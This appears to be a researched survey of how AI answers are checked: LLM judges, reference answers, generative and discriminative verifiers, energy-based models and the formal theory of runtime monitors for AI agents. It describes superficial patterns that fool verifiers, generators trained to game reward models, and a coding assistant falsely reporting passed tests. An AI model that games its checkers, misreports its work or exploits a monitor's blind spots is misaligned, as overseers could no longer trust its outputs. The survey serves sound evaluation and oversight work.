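| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factual | Random | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Random | 0.350 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Unlike the two judges that failed the test, the judge that passed never accepted a version that made the agent worse. But it rejected so many improvements that its average final score on factual questions was the lowest of the four, below even random decisions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the test predicts which kind of mistake a judge will make, but not how well the agent will finally perform.

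Even that is tentative, because there were so few runs. On factual questions, the range of scores for the judge that passed overlapped with the range for random decisions. On mathematics, the judge did worse than random in both runs, but even the answer key did barely better than random.

### Harder problems and better generators

In the hidden-solver model, how well a judge performs depends mostly on its own competence. Zhou and colleagues tested what else matters by having 15 models answer questions and judge each other's answers. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. They measured a question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly, with 64 attempts per model.

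Judges recognised correct answers more reliably when the problems were easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. The judges' written reasoning helps explain this. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the result with the proposed answer, much as the hidden-solver model assumes. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. The hidden-solver model would predict such a mistake in every false rejection, so it seems to describe part of what judges do but not all of it. (A language model searched for the mistakes, and it may have missed some.)

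Better generators make mistakes that are harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. This is one example, but rejection rates fell as generators improved in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. The researchers used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the fall isn't simply due to stronger generators failing on different problems.

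The same judge accepted 32% of the incorrect solutions from one generator and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on that model's solutions would have been below 59%.

Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators make more surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. The judge and the stronger generator in this example also come from the same developer, so shared mistakes may have contributed. Zhou and colleagues cite other research in which judging worked especially well when the judge and generator came from different model families.

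More capable judges were better overall, but the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem:

- On medium problems, which the models solved in 40–50% of attempts, judges' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their own ability to solve problems.
- On hard problems, solved in 10–30% of attempts, greater ability helped little. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard questions about written passages judges did worse than chance.
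- On easy problems, solved in 80–90% of attempts, accuracy rose steadily at first and then sharply among judges that could solve about 90% of them.

(The paper's introduction says instead that ability stops mattering on easy problems and has a threshold effect on hard ones, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

A stronger judge also helps less when the generator is strong. GPT-4o was a better judge than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, but its advantage shrank as generators improved, because both judges missed most of the stronger generators' errors. These models are now old. Newer judges may catch more errors, but they also have to judge newer generators.

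### Where the claim comes from

According to Zhou and colleagues, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) had already found that a judge's performance depends considerably on whether it can answer the question itself.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on a similar idea. They reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others should also have trouble telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. They collected 350 pairs of responses by GPT-4o, one correct and one wrong, to questions it answered inconsistently. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to identify the correct response. A judge got no credit for a pair if its choice changed with the order.

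Tan and colleagues then asked four judges to answer the same questions themselves:

| Model | All: solved | All: judged correctly | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
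| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Three of the four models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, and Tan and colleagues concluded that the two abilities are highly correlated. But large differences in opposite directions offset each other in the overall figures. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it and judged code worse than they wrote it. There were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, though the direction was the same for every model.

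The judges also had instructions to write their own answer before comparing the two responses. They were therefore solving the problem as well as judging, so the similarity is weak evidence of how a judge behaves without that instruction.

GPT-4o did poorly on JudgeBench, scoring 50.9% when it only had to name the better response. Tan and colleagues later added OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which scored 80.9% at its highest setting. The original result therefore reflects the limits of 2024 models more than the difficulty of judging itself.

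### Judges that don't solve the problem

A judge that isn't told to solve the problem first may be influenced mainly by how convincing the answer looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer measures plausibility instead of correctness. The study used self-play training to produce answers that judges scored highly, and the false acceptance rate was 71.9%. It fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the proposed one. Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not remove the problem, and neither did using a stronger judge or several judges.

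The hidden-solver model predicts that a judge will rarely accept a wrong answer when there are many possible answers, because two independent mistakes will rarely match. It also predicts that a judge will reject every correct answer it could not find itself if it accepts only answers that match its own. A judge with a competence of 0.6 would reject 40% of correct answers this way.

### Judging better than one can solve

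A judge can sometimes do better than the hidden-solver model allows, because it has a way to test an answer without finding the right one. Suppose someone claims that 4,387 × 2,916 = 12,792,493. The last digits, 7 and 6, multiply to 42, so the product must end in 2 and the claim is false. A judge that can do only this check will accept every correct product. If wrong products end in random digits, it will also accept a tenth of those. Its AUC is then

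½ (1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.95,

even though its competence at multiplying large numbers is close to zero, for which the hidden-solver model would allow an AUC of only about 0.5.

Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model. They mention checks of units, of boundary conditions (whether a formula gives the right result in an extreme case) and of a single step in a proof. These checks also explain why wrong answers from weak generators are easier to catch, since a judge that can't solve the problem can still detect a self-contradiction. Better generators make fewer errors of this kind, so the judge has to rely more on its own solution.

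The model also excludes judges that are given a rubric. A rubric supplies the standard, like the lists of required facts for medical notes, so the judge doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

Outside evidence could also let a model judge an answer it did not know, though searching for it takes more computation. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first relies on what it already knows. If it isn't confident enough, it searches the web and judges the answer again, with a second confidence threshold.

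Training can also make a weak model into a better judge. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct response in 40.9% of pairs. A reward model, which outputs a score instead of text, reached 62.3% after being trained from the same small model on examples of preferred responses. That is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.3%, though on coding the reward model did no better than chance. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring rules, under which a judge can lose credit if its choice changes when the responses are shown in a different order. A reward model avoids this because it scores each response separately.

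The most striking example seems to come from medicine. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, gave six models short clinical descriptions and asked whether a statement followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither. They also asked the models to judge true-or-false statements about the reasoning each question required. The models averaged 25% on the original questions and 91.8% on the true-or-false statements.

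One description was of a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a large dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. According to the statement, the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The correct response was "contradiction", because the drug is dangerous for someone with such poor kidney function. The models averaged 4% on questions of this type. But they almost always agreed with another statement that the dose was unsafe because severe kidney disease increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid.

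This shows that models can recognise a relevant fact and still fail to use it. It is weaker evidence that they can judge answers they could not have found, because the true-or-false statement supplies the fact that the original question required them to think of. A test that compared judging with solving would give the model the original question and a proposed response, then ask whether the response is correct. The scores on the two tasks are also not directly comparable, because guessing would give 50% on the true-or-false statements and 33% on the original questions.

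There were only ten questions of each type, and some of the expected answers are doubtful. Under the study's template, "the drug works" contradicts the results of a trial with no comparison group. But such a trial doesn't show that the drug fails, and the study's own discussion treats "neither" as the correct response.

In a follow-up study, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim more directly that judges do better than solvers. They had one language model answer clinical questions by following a set procedure, and had a verifier check its reasoning. They counted the verifier as correct if it approved correct answers and objected to wrong ones, and they report that it often outperformed the solver.

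The published figures don't support this. In all 32 combinations of model, question type and setting, the verifier's accuracy is identical to the solver's accuracy before any corrections. For example, both figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one type of question are 79.7%. A verifier that approved every answer would get the same scores. The verifiers may have done more than that, but these results don't show it.

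### Giving the judge the answer

The simplest remedy is to give the judge a reference answer, so it only has to decide whether the proposed answer means the same thing. In the hidden-solver model, this raises c to 1, so the formula gives an AUC of 1 for any number of possible answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on questions from four sets, and the judges' accuracy was mostly above 90% when the reference answers were correct.

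They then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. The judges' task was still to compare the proposed answer with the reference, so they should have accepted answers that matched the wrong reference and rejected the others. In one version of the test, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The results for SciQ, a set of science questions, were among the worst:

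| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the proposed answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama and Qwen scored lower because they often ignored the reference and judged by what they believed. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge believed, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. The judges could therefore compare an answer with the reference, but often didn't when they disagreed with the reference.

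Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy than the 7B version, perhaps because it was more confident in its own knowledge. Explicit instructions to follow the reference helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, so the problem is much smaller for at least one newer model.

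Random replacements are often absurd in a way that real reference answers seldom are. With plausible but wrong replacements, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues worry about facts that have changed since a judge's training, but judges followed the reference more closely on questions whose answers change quickly. They followed it least when the answer was stable and well known, which is when a surprising reference is most likely to be a mistake.

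A judge that overrides a wrong answer key might do some good, but its verdict doesn't show that it overrode the key. Someone who sees only "incorrect" can't tell whether the answer differed from the key or the judge rejected the key. The judge would be more useful if it compared the answer with the key as instructed and separately reported any key it thought was wrong.

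## Does a checker judge better when it writes out its reasoning?

Many of the judges in the last section solved the problem in writing before giving a verdict. A generative verifier works this way, while a discriminative verifier outputs only a score. Writing lets a model work through a calculation or test a step, which should help it judge better. But it also takes far more computation, and a misleading answer can introduce errors into the reasoning. The effect of the reasoning is hard to isolate because the verifiers that researchers compare usually also differ in size or training.

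### A language model with a scoring output

Developers build a discriminative verifier by replacing the part of a language model that writes text with a small component that outputs a single number, much as Lenin and colleagues did to build HaloGuard 2.0. The verifier processes the problem and a proposed answer once, in a single forward pass, and writes nothing.

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained such a verifier from a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters). They had ten language models answer each of a set of mathematics problems, and a program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. They dropped every problem that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, since it offered no contrast to learn from, and trained the verifier on 11,420 groups of answers.

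The training compares each right answer with each wrong one. If the right answer has score r₁ and the wrong one r₂, the loss is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the right answer scores 1.2 and the wrong one −0.8. The difference is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were the other way round, the loss would be 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller, which pushes right answers above wrong ones. (A second term keeps the scores close to zero.)

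The comparison depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to both does not change it. The verifier therefore learns to rank answers, and its top-ranked answer may still be wrong. It also needs a threshold to accept or reject a single answer.

### Training a verifier to explain its ratings

A generative verifier keeps the component that writes text. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model instructed to examine an answer and end with a verdict. Zhang et al. and Mahan et al. published early papers on generative verifiers in 2024. In 2022, Saunders et al. had already compared how well models generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and write critiques.

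Developers can also train a model for the task. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to read a question with two proposed answers, write out its reasoning, and rate each answer from 0 to 10. They converted a rating v into a probability,

p = 0.1 + 0.08v,

and gave the model a reward of log p if the answer was right and log(1 − p) if it was wrong. For a right answer, a rating of 10 earns −0.11, a rating of 5 earns −0.69, and a rating of 0 earns −2.30. Confident mistakes cost the most, so a model that can't tell does best with a rating in the middle.

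The reward depends only on the ratings. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the training doesn't ensure that it explains the rating.

Before training, the model rated almost everything highly. After training, it was much better at recognising when both answers were wrong, even if they were the same wrong answer, which a majority vote can't detect.

The trained verifier also solved problems about as well as the original model. It correctly answered 78% of the questions in AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, compared with 77% before training. It could therefore write a replacement answer, unlike a discriminative verifier, which no longer has the component that writes text.

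### What the reasoning costs

Suppose a generator writes N candidate answers and a verifier checks each one M times. Repeating the check can help a generative verifier, whose reasoning varies between runs. The system then writes N candidates and NM pieces of reasoning, or

N(1 + M) long texts.

If a verifier writes out its reasoning and checks each of 32 candidates twice, the system must generate 96 long texts, made up of 32 candidates and 64 checks. A discriminative verifier gives a candidate the same score every time, so one check is enough, and the system needs only the 32 candidate texts and 32 forward passes.

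Montgomery and colleagues measured resource use on AIME 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the candidates, and Heimdall, a generative verifier of the same size, checked them. The table gives averages per question for 32 candidates.

| Step | Arithmetic operations | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidates | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each candidate once, discriminative | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.7 seconds |
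| Checking each candidate twice, Heimdall | 6.2 × 10^16 | 3,424 seconds |

Even a single check by Heimdall takes nearly 76 times as many operations as a score from the discriminative verifier. Much of that difference comes from Heimdall having about 21 times as many parameters. The difference in time is even larger, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

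### Comparing verifiers on the same budget

A system that uses less compute for checking can write more candidates, so Montgomery and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier using the same total compute for writing and checking.

They used the discriminative scores in several ways. The simplest is to choose the candidate with the highest score, but with many candidates, a wrong one is more likely to get a high score by accident. The other methods combine the scores with a vote. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same answer. "Pessimistic verification" gives each answer the value

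average score − 0.5 × ln N/(n + 1),

where n of the N candidates reached that answer. Suppose that among 32 candidates, one answer appears once with a score of 0.95, and another appears 12 times with an average of 0.70. The first has the higher score, but its value is only 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08. The second has a value of 0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57, so the system chooses it.

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with 32 candidates. LiveBench Math is another set of math questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

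| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no choice | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On all three sets of mathematics questions, the scores alone did worse than a majority vote with no verifier. They helped only when combined with the vote. Even then, most of the improvement came from voting. On AIME 2025, the vote added 14.7 percentage points and the scores added another 2.5.

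The researchers also combined Heimdall's verdicts with a vote. Heimdall was most efficient with two checks per candidate. Compared with that setting, the discriminative system was more accurate on AIME 2025 at budgets below 2.2 × 10^16 operations, or 22.5 minutes, per question. Heimdall was more accurate at larger budgets, because extra candidates eventually add little. When Heimdall checked each candidate once, the discriminative system was more accurate at every budget tested, up to 128 candidates.

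The discriminative system's largest lead was 15.3 percentage points, with a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is roughly enough time for Heimdall to check two candidates or for the discriminative verifier to score 16. A majority vote over the 16 candidates alone would account for most of the lead, since using the scores never improved on a plain vote by more than 5.1 points on AIME 2025.

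These results show how to use a limited compute budget, but not which verifier is better at judging a given answer, which may well be Heimdall. At 2.2 × 10^16 operations, the two systems are equally accurate, but the discriminative system has about 34 candidates and Heimdall only about nine. Heimdall's verdicts must therefore have been more useful per candidate, although its size as well as its reasoning may explain this. The quality of each verdict matters for a guard that judges a single chatbot answer, because it can't make up for a weaker verdict with more candidates.

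A generative verifier can also save computation by signaling when to stop generating candidate answers. Garg and colleagues used theirs to rate two candidates and generated more only if both appeared wrong. With a larger generator, Qwen3-32B, this method answered 77% of AIME 2025 questions correctly and used 25% fewer tokens than a majority vote.

### Stopping at the verdict

Some generative verifiers give their verdict before they explain it, so a user who needs only the verdict can stop them early. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) tested this with a two-billion-parameter verifier that compares a coding assistant's report with the evidence and lists each unsupported passage and the type of error. For example, the assistant may claim that all tests passed when the log shows two failures.

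The list always starts with the same seven tokens. The eighth either closes an empty list, meaning the verifier found no errors, or opens the first entry. The eighth token therefore determines the verdict before the verifier has described any error.

Gong and Chen ran the verifier on 2,015 reports in three ways: it wrote the full list, stopped after eight tokens, or received the seven fixed tokens in its input and wrote only the eighth.

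| What the verifier writes | Tokens written | Time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 95,134 | 446.4 seconds | 83.41 |
| First eight tokens | 16,120 | 99.5 seconds | 83.66 |
| Deciding token only | 2,015 | 67.7 seconds | 83.43 |

Writing only the deciding token took 85% less time than writing the full list of errors, with almost no change in accuracy. The checker falsely accepted 226 of the 1,014 reports with unsupported claims and falsely rejected 87 of the other 1,001, compared with 227 and 86 when it wrote the full list. The figures differ slightly because the calculations round differently, and because the program that reads the full list ignores any error whose quoted passage doesn't appear in the report.

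Supplying the seven tokens took 32% less time than stopping after eight. That saving fell to between 7% and 27% when the researchers ran the model on more efficient software. A developer also can't see from the early verdict where the problem is. A sensible compromise would be to get the verdict first and write the list only for rejected reports.

It is not surprising that the accuracy hardly changed. This verifier gives its verdict before it describes the errors, and a language model writes from left to right, so the description can't affect the verdict. The result therefore doesn't tell us whether reasoning before the verdict would help.

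### Answers that fool the verifier

Reasoning before a verdict may also make a verifier easier to mislead. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the answers to 471 mathematics problems with 13 types of superficial pattern, such as stray symbols, meaningless text, or a bare claim that the answer is right. The verifiers had the reference answers, so they should have rejected every replacement.

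The table gives each verifier's highest false acceptance rate across the six pattern types in the paper's main results.

| Verifier | Kind | Highest false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | generative | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | generative | 37.8% |
| General-Verifier | generative, trained to verify | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | generative | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 1.3% |
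| xVerify-3B | discriminative | 1.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | discriminative | 0.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that discriminative verifiers are more robust than generative ones. They suggest that a pattern can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes, which can't happen to a discriminative verifier because it writes none. They also suggest that training only on verdicts of right or wrong teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

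Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is limited. The two discriminative verifiers belong to one family, and Qwen2.5-72B did nearly as well while writing out its reasoning. Specialising in mathematics seems to matter too. Across all the patterns, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% on average, compared with 1.2% for the general model of the same size. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same data, one to write out its reasoning and one to judge without doing so.

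A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict how easily it could be fooled. Huang and colleagues tested General-Verifier and xVerify-3B on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. Of the answers each verifier accepted, 90% were right. General-Verifier accepted 86% of the right answers and xVerify-3B accepted 78%, but General-Verifier was far easier to fool.

How often a verifier is fooled also depends heavily on which patterns it is tested with. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhao in which single symbols and generic opening phrases led Qwen2.5-72B to accept 66.8% of bad answers on average, although it resisted almost all of Huang and colleagues' patterns. Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will pass another.

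Verifiers that only score can also respond to style. According to the survey, process reward models, which score each step of a solution, reward surface form over valid logic. When researchers trained a generator to raise such a model's scores, 43% of the gain disappeared once they rephrased the answers.

### Two kinds of mistake

Scoring models also make many mistakes on answers that nobody designed to fool them. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of three such models, which had no reference answers. They took correct answers and put errors in half of them by changing numbers in the mathematics or adding bugs to the code. They then used a threshold to turn each score into a verdict.

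| Scoring model | Task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% |

AceMath-7B-RM rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected about two in five right ones. In this test, where half the answers were wrong, about 97% of the answers it accepted were right, as were 29% of those it rejected. It would suit a system that can easily get another answer after a rejection, but not one that permanently discards rejected answers.

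The 2.0% may be optimistic, because a changed number often contradicts the working around it, and a verifier can detect that contradiction without solving the problem.

RM-Mistral-7B had the opposite tendency and accepted more than half of the faulty programs. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that verifiers built from language models generally lean towards accepting, and they cite one with 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on a set of mathematics problems. They treat AceMath-7B-RM as an exception. We therefore can't tell which kind of mistake a verifier will make more often just from knowing that it outputs only a score.

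### Energy-based models

A score can also be used to produce an answer. An energy-based model is a learned function E(x, y) that takes a problem x and a complete candidate y and outputs a number, called the energy. The energy is low if the candidate satisfies the constraints and high if it violates them. To solve the problem, a search looks for

the y that makes E(x, y) as small as possible.

For example, suppose the energy of a hospital rota is the number of times a nurse works two nights in a row, plus 1 if night three isn't covered by C, the only nurse trained for it. (A real energy-based model would learn its energy function from data.) A search can start from the four-night rota A, B, B, C, change one night at a time, and keep any change that lowers the energy.

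| Rota | Consecutive nights | C missing on night three | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The energy function only scored rotas, but together with the search it produced a valid one that nobody had proposed, so a scorer combined with a search is a generator.

The search doesn't always succeed. Suppose it starts from A, C, A, C, which has an energy of 1 because C is not on duty on night three. Putting C there makes C work two pairs of consecutive nights and raises the energy to 2. No other change to a single night brings the energy below 1, so the search is stuck, even though rotas with an energy of 0 exist.

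### Is Kona a generator?

Logical Intelligence says that its energy-based model, Kona, is not a generator. But the company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) says that Kona "simultaneously generates complete reasoning traces". A trace is a plan or a chain of steps towards an answer, and Kona represents it as a set of numbers that can vary smoothly. Kona can then estimate how a small change to each number would affect the energy, and revise the trace to lower it. The company says that Kona can also score unfinished traces and identify which part violates a constraint.

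Kona as a whole is therefore a generator, like the rota search. It would be a checking-only evaluator if another program supplied the plans and Kona only compared each plan's energy with a threshold.

A search can exploit errors in a learned energy function. If the function gives a low energy to some invalid plans, a checker will accept one only when somebody proposes it, but a search for the lowest energy may find them directly.

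Kona's 96.2% success rate at sudoku comes from a demonstration that the company ran itself. Logical Intelligence reports that Kona took an average of 313 milliseconds per puzzle, and that a group of leading language models solved only 2% between them. The best of these, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The company puts the cost of running Kona at about $4 for nearly 13,000 solved puzzles, compared with around $11,000 for the language models. (Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.)

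The company had trained Kona, but not the language models, on sudoku. It also stopped the language models from running code, because they could have written a short program that solves the puzzles by trying possibilities. It argues that this would have tested their coding instead of their reasoning. Barring code is a fair way to compare how the models reason, but the comparison doesn't show that someone who needs a sudoku solved should prefer Kona to an ordinary program.

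Anyone using Kona as a checker would also need to know how often it gives a low energy to an invalid grid or a high energy to a valid one. The company's account of the demonstration includes neither figure.

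## What can a monitor enforce if it can only stop an action?

Unlike a checker of finished answers, a monitor that watches a running program has to decide whether to allow each action before it happens. If the program is an AI agent with access to a bank account, for example, the monitor can't take back a payment. Its simplest response to a forbidden action is to stop the program. In the early 2000s, computer scientists worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping the program.

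In this theory, an execution, or run, is a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and a policy is a set of allowed runs. For example, a policy that limits an agent to $50 per payment allows the run "pay 20, pay 45" and forbids "pay 20, pay 70".

Schneider explains in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can't enforce some rules because it sees only a single run of a program, not what the program would have done in others. Suppose a hospital chatbot must not reveal who is a patient. It answers "I can't discuss that" about patients and "nobody by that name is here" about everyone else. Neither reply names a patient, but the difference between them reveals who the patients are. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that has the same effect, such as requiring the first reply for everyone.

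### Safety and liveness

A safety property, in the technical sense, is a rule whose every violation happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that

every run that starts with σ′ breaks the rule.

The payment limit is a safety property, because nothing the agent does after paying $70 changes the fact that it paid too much. Rules that have nothing to do with danger, such as "never use the letter e", can also be safety properties.

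A liveness property is a rule that a program can still satisfy after any finite run. Formally, for every finite run σ,

some run that starts with σ obeys the rule.

"Every opened file is eventually closed" is a liveness property. A program that has opened a file and written to it has not yet satisfied this property, but can still do so by closing the file. Many rules combine a liveness property with a safety property, such as "Pay the invoice eventually, and never pay more than $50."

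### Why stopping enforces only safety

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), set two requirements for a monitor that enforces a rule:

- Soundness: the run that actually takes place obeys the rule, whatever the program tried to do.
- Transparency: if the program's own run would have obeyed the rule, the monitor leaves it unchanged.

Without transparency, enforcement would be trivial, since a monitor could block everything.

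Suppose a rule requires programs to close every file they open, and a monitor can only allow an action or stop the program. If the monitor allows a program to open a file, the program may do nothing more and leave the file open, which violates soundness. If the monitor stops any program that tries to open a file, it also stops those that would have closed it, which violates transparency. The same dilemma arises whenever a run that breaks a rule could still go on to satisfy it.

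A monitor also can't enforce a rule that every program must eventually finish, but for a different reason. It can't distinguish an endless run from a long one, so whenever it stops a program, it may cut off a run that was about to finish.

Neither problem arises with a safety property. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the run so far, with that action added, would obey the rule. If the action would break the rule, nothing the program did later could repair the violation, so stopping the program prevents no valid run. Ligatti and colleagues call such monitors truncation automata and prove that they can enforce exactly those safety properties that meet two conditions. The rule must allow a run with no actions, so that the monitor can stop the program at the start, and there must be a procedure that decides whether any finite run obeys the rule. Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle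 for the monitor than for a checker of whole programs, because the monitor checks only what the program has done so far, not everything it might do.

In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service. But the seller may do nothing, and a monitor that can only stop actions cannot make the seller provide the service.

A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, though perhaps not a useful one. Suppose a program may take at most 100 actions while a file is open. If the file is still open after 100, the monitor stops the program before it takes another, so the program obeys the rule without ever closing the file.

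### Holding actions back

The same three researchers had described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, in *Edit Automata* (2003). Besides stopping the program, it can suppress an action or insert one that the program did not request. Suppose a program opens a file, writes to it, and finishes without closing it. A monitor that can only stop the program leaves the file open, but an edit automaton can insert the missing "close" if it receives a signal when the program finishes.

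An edit automaton can also enforce the rule without adding any actions of its own. It holds "open" and "write" back while reporting to the program that they have happened, and carries them out only when "close" arrives:

| The program requests | Actions held back | Actions carried out now |
|---|---|---|
| open | open | none |
| write | open, write | none |
| close | none | open, write, close |
| open | open | none |
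| nothing more | open | none |

The second "open" never takes effect, so the program leaves no file open. Databases use a similar method for transactions, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every "infinite renewal property" that meets the two conditions for truncation automata. A rule is a renewal property if, for every endless run σ,

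σ obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do.

An allowed endless run therefore keeps reaching points where everything so far obeys the rule, and at each one the monitor can release the actions it has held back. A forbidden endless run has only finitely many such points, and the monitor releases nothing after the last one.

The definition puts no condition on finite runs. If every program eventually finishes, a monitor that can hold all actions back can enforce any rule that meets the two conditions. Among programs that may run forever, the results vary:

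| Rule | Type | Enforceable by stopping? | Enforceable by holding back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay above the limit | safety | yes | yes |
| A program that does anything must eventually run an audit | liveness | no | yes |
| Requests for credentials must lead to a login, but never as administrator | neither | no | yes |
| The program closes its only file each time it opens it | liveness | no | yes |
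| The program eventually closes each of its two files | liveness | no | no |
| The program eventually finishes | liveness | no | no |

Two files are harder to handle than one because their open periods can overlap. Suppose the program opens file 1, opens file 2, closes and reopens file 1, closes and reopens file 2, and repeats the last two steps forever. It closes every file it opens, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions it has held back.

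A monitor that only holds back and releases the program's own actions generates none itself, so it is still only checking. An evaluator that only checks can therefore enforce more than safety properties if it can delay the actions it checks. A monitor that inserts "close" does more than check, because it generates an action.

The two requirements also allow a monitor to change a forbidden run in any way, as long as the result obeys the rule. A monitor enforces the rule whether it inserts "close", which saves what the program wrote, or discards "open, write", which loses it.

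Developers face a similar choice when they screen a chatbot's replies. If the application shows each word as the model writes it, a guard like HaloGuard 2.0 can only cut the reply short. If the application holds the reply until the guard has read it all, the user sees no part of a rejected reply but waits longer for every accepted one.

### Actions that a monitor can't block

Holding an action back works only if nothing outside depends on it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the recipient's answer, and then decide not to send it. Many AI agent actions are similar, since an agent that searches the web or queries a database needs the result before it can choose its next step. A monitor also can't insert some actions, for example because it lacks a secret key.

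A monitor can see some other events but not prevent them, such as the passage of time. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may have to wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property, because nobody can undo a wait that was too long. But a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, since time keeps passing. If the limit is measured in the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program is enough.

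Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A further condition then applies. If the rule allows a run σ, and an action u that the monitor can only observe might come next, then

the rule must also allow σ followed by u.

Otherwise the monitor must allow σ, because σ obeys the rule, and then can't stop u from breaking it. So every violation must come from an action the monitor can block.

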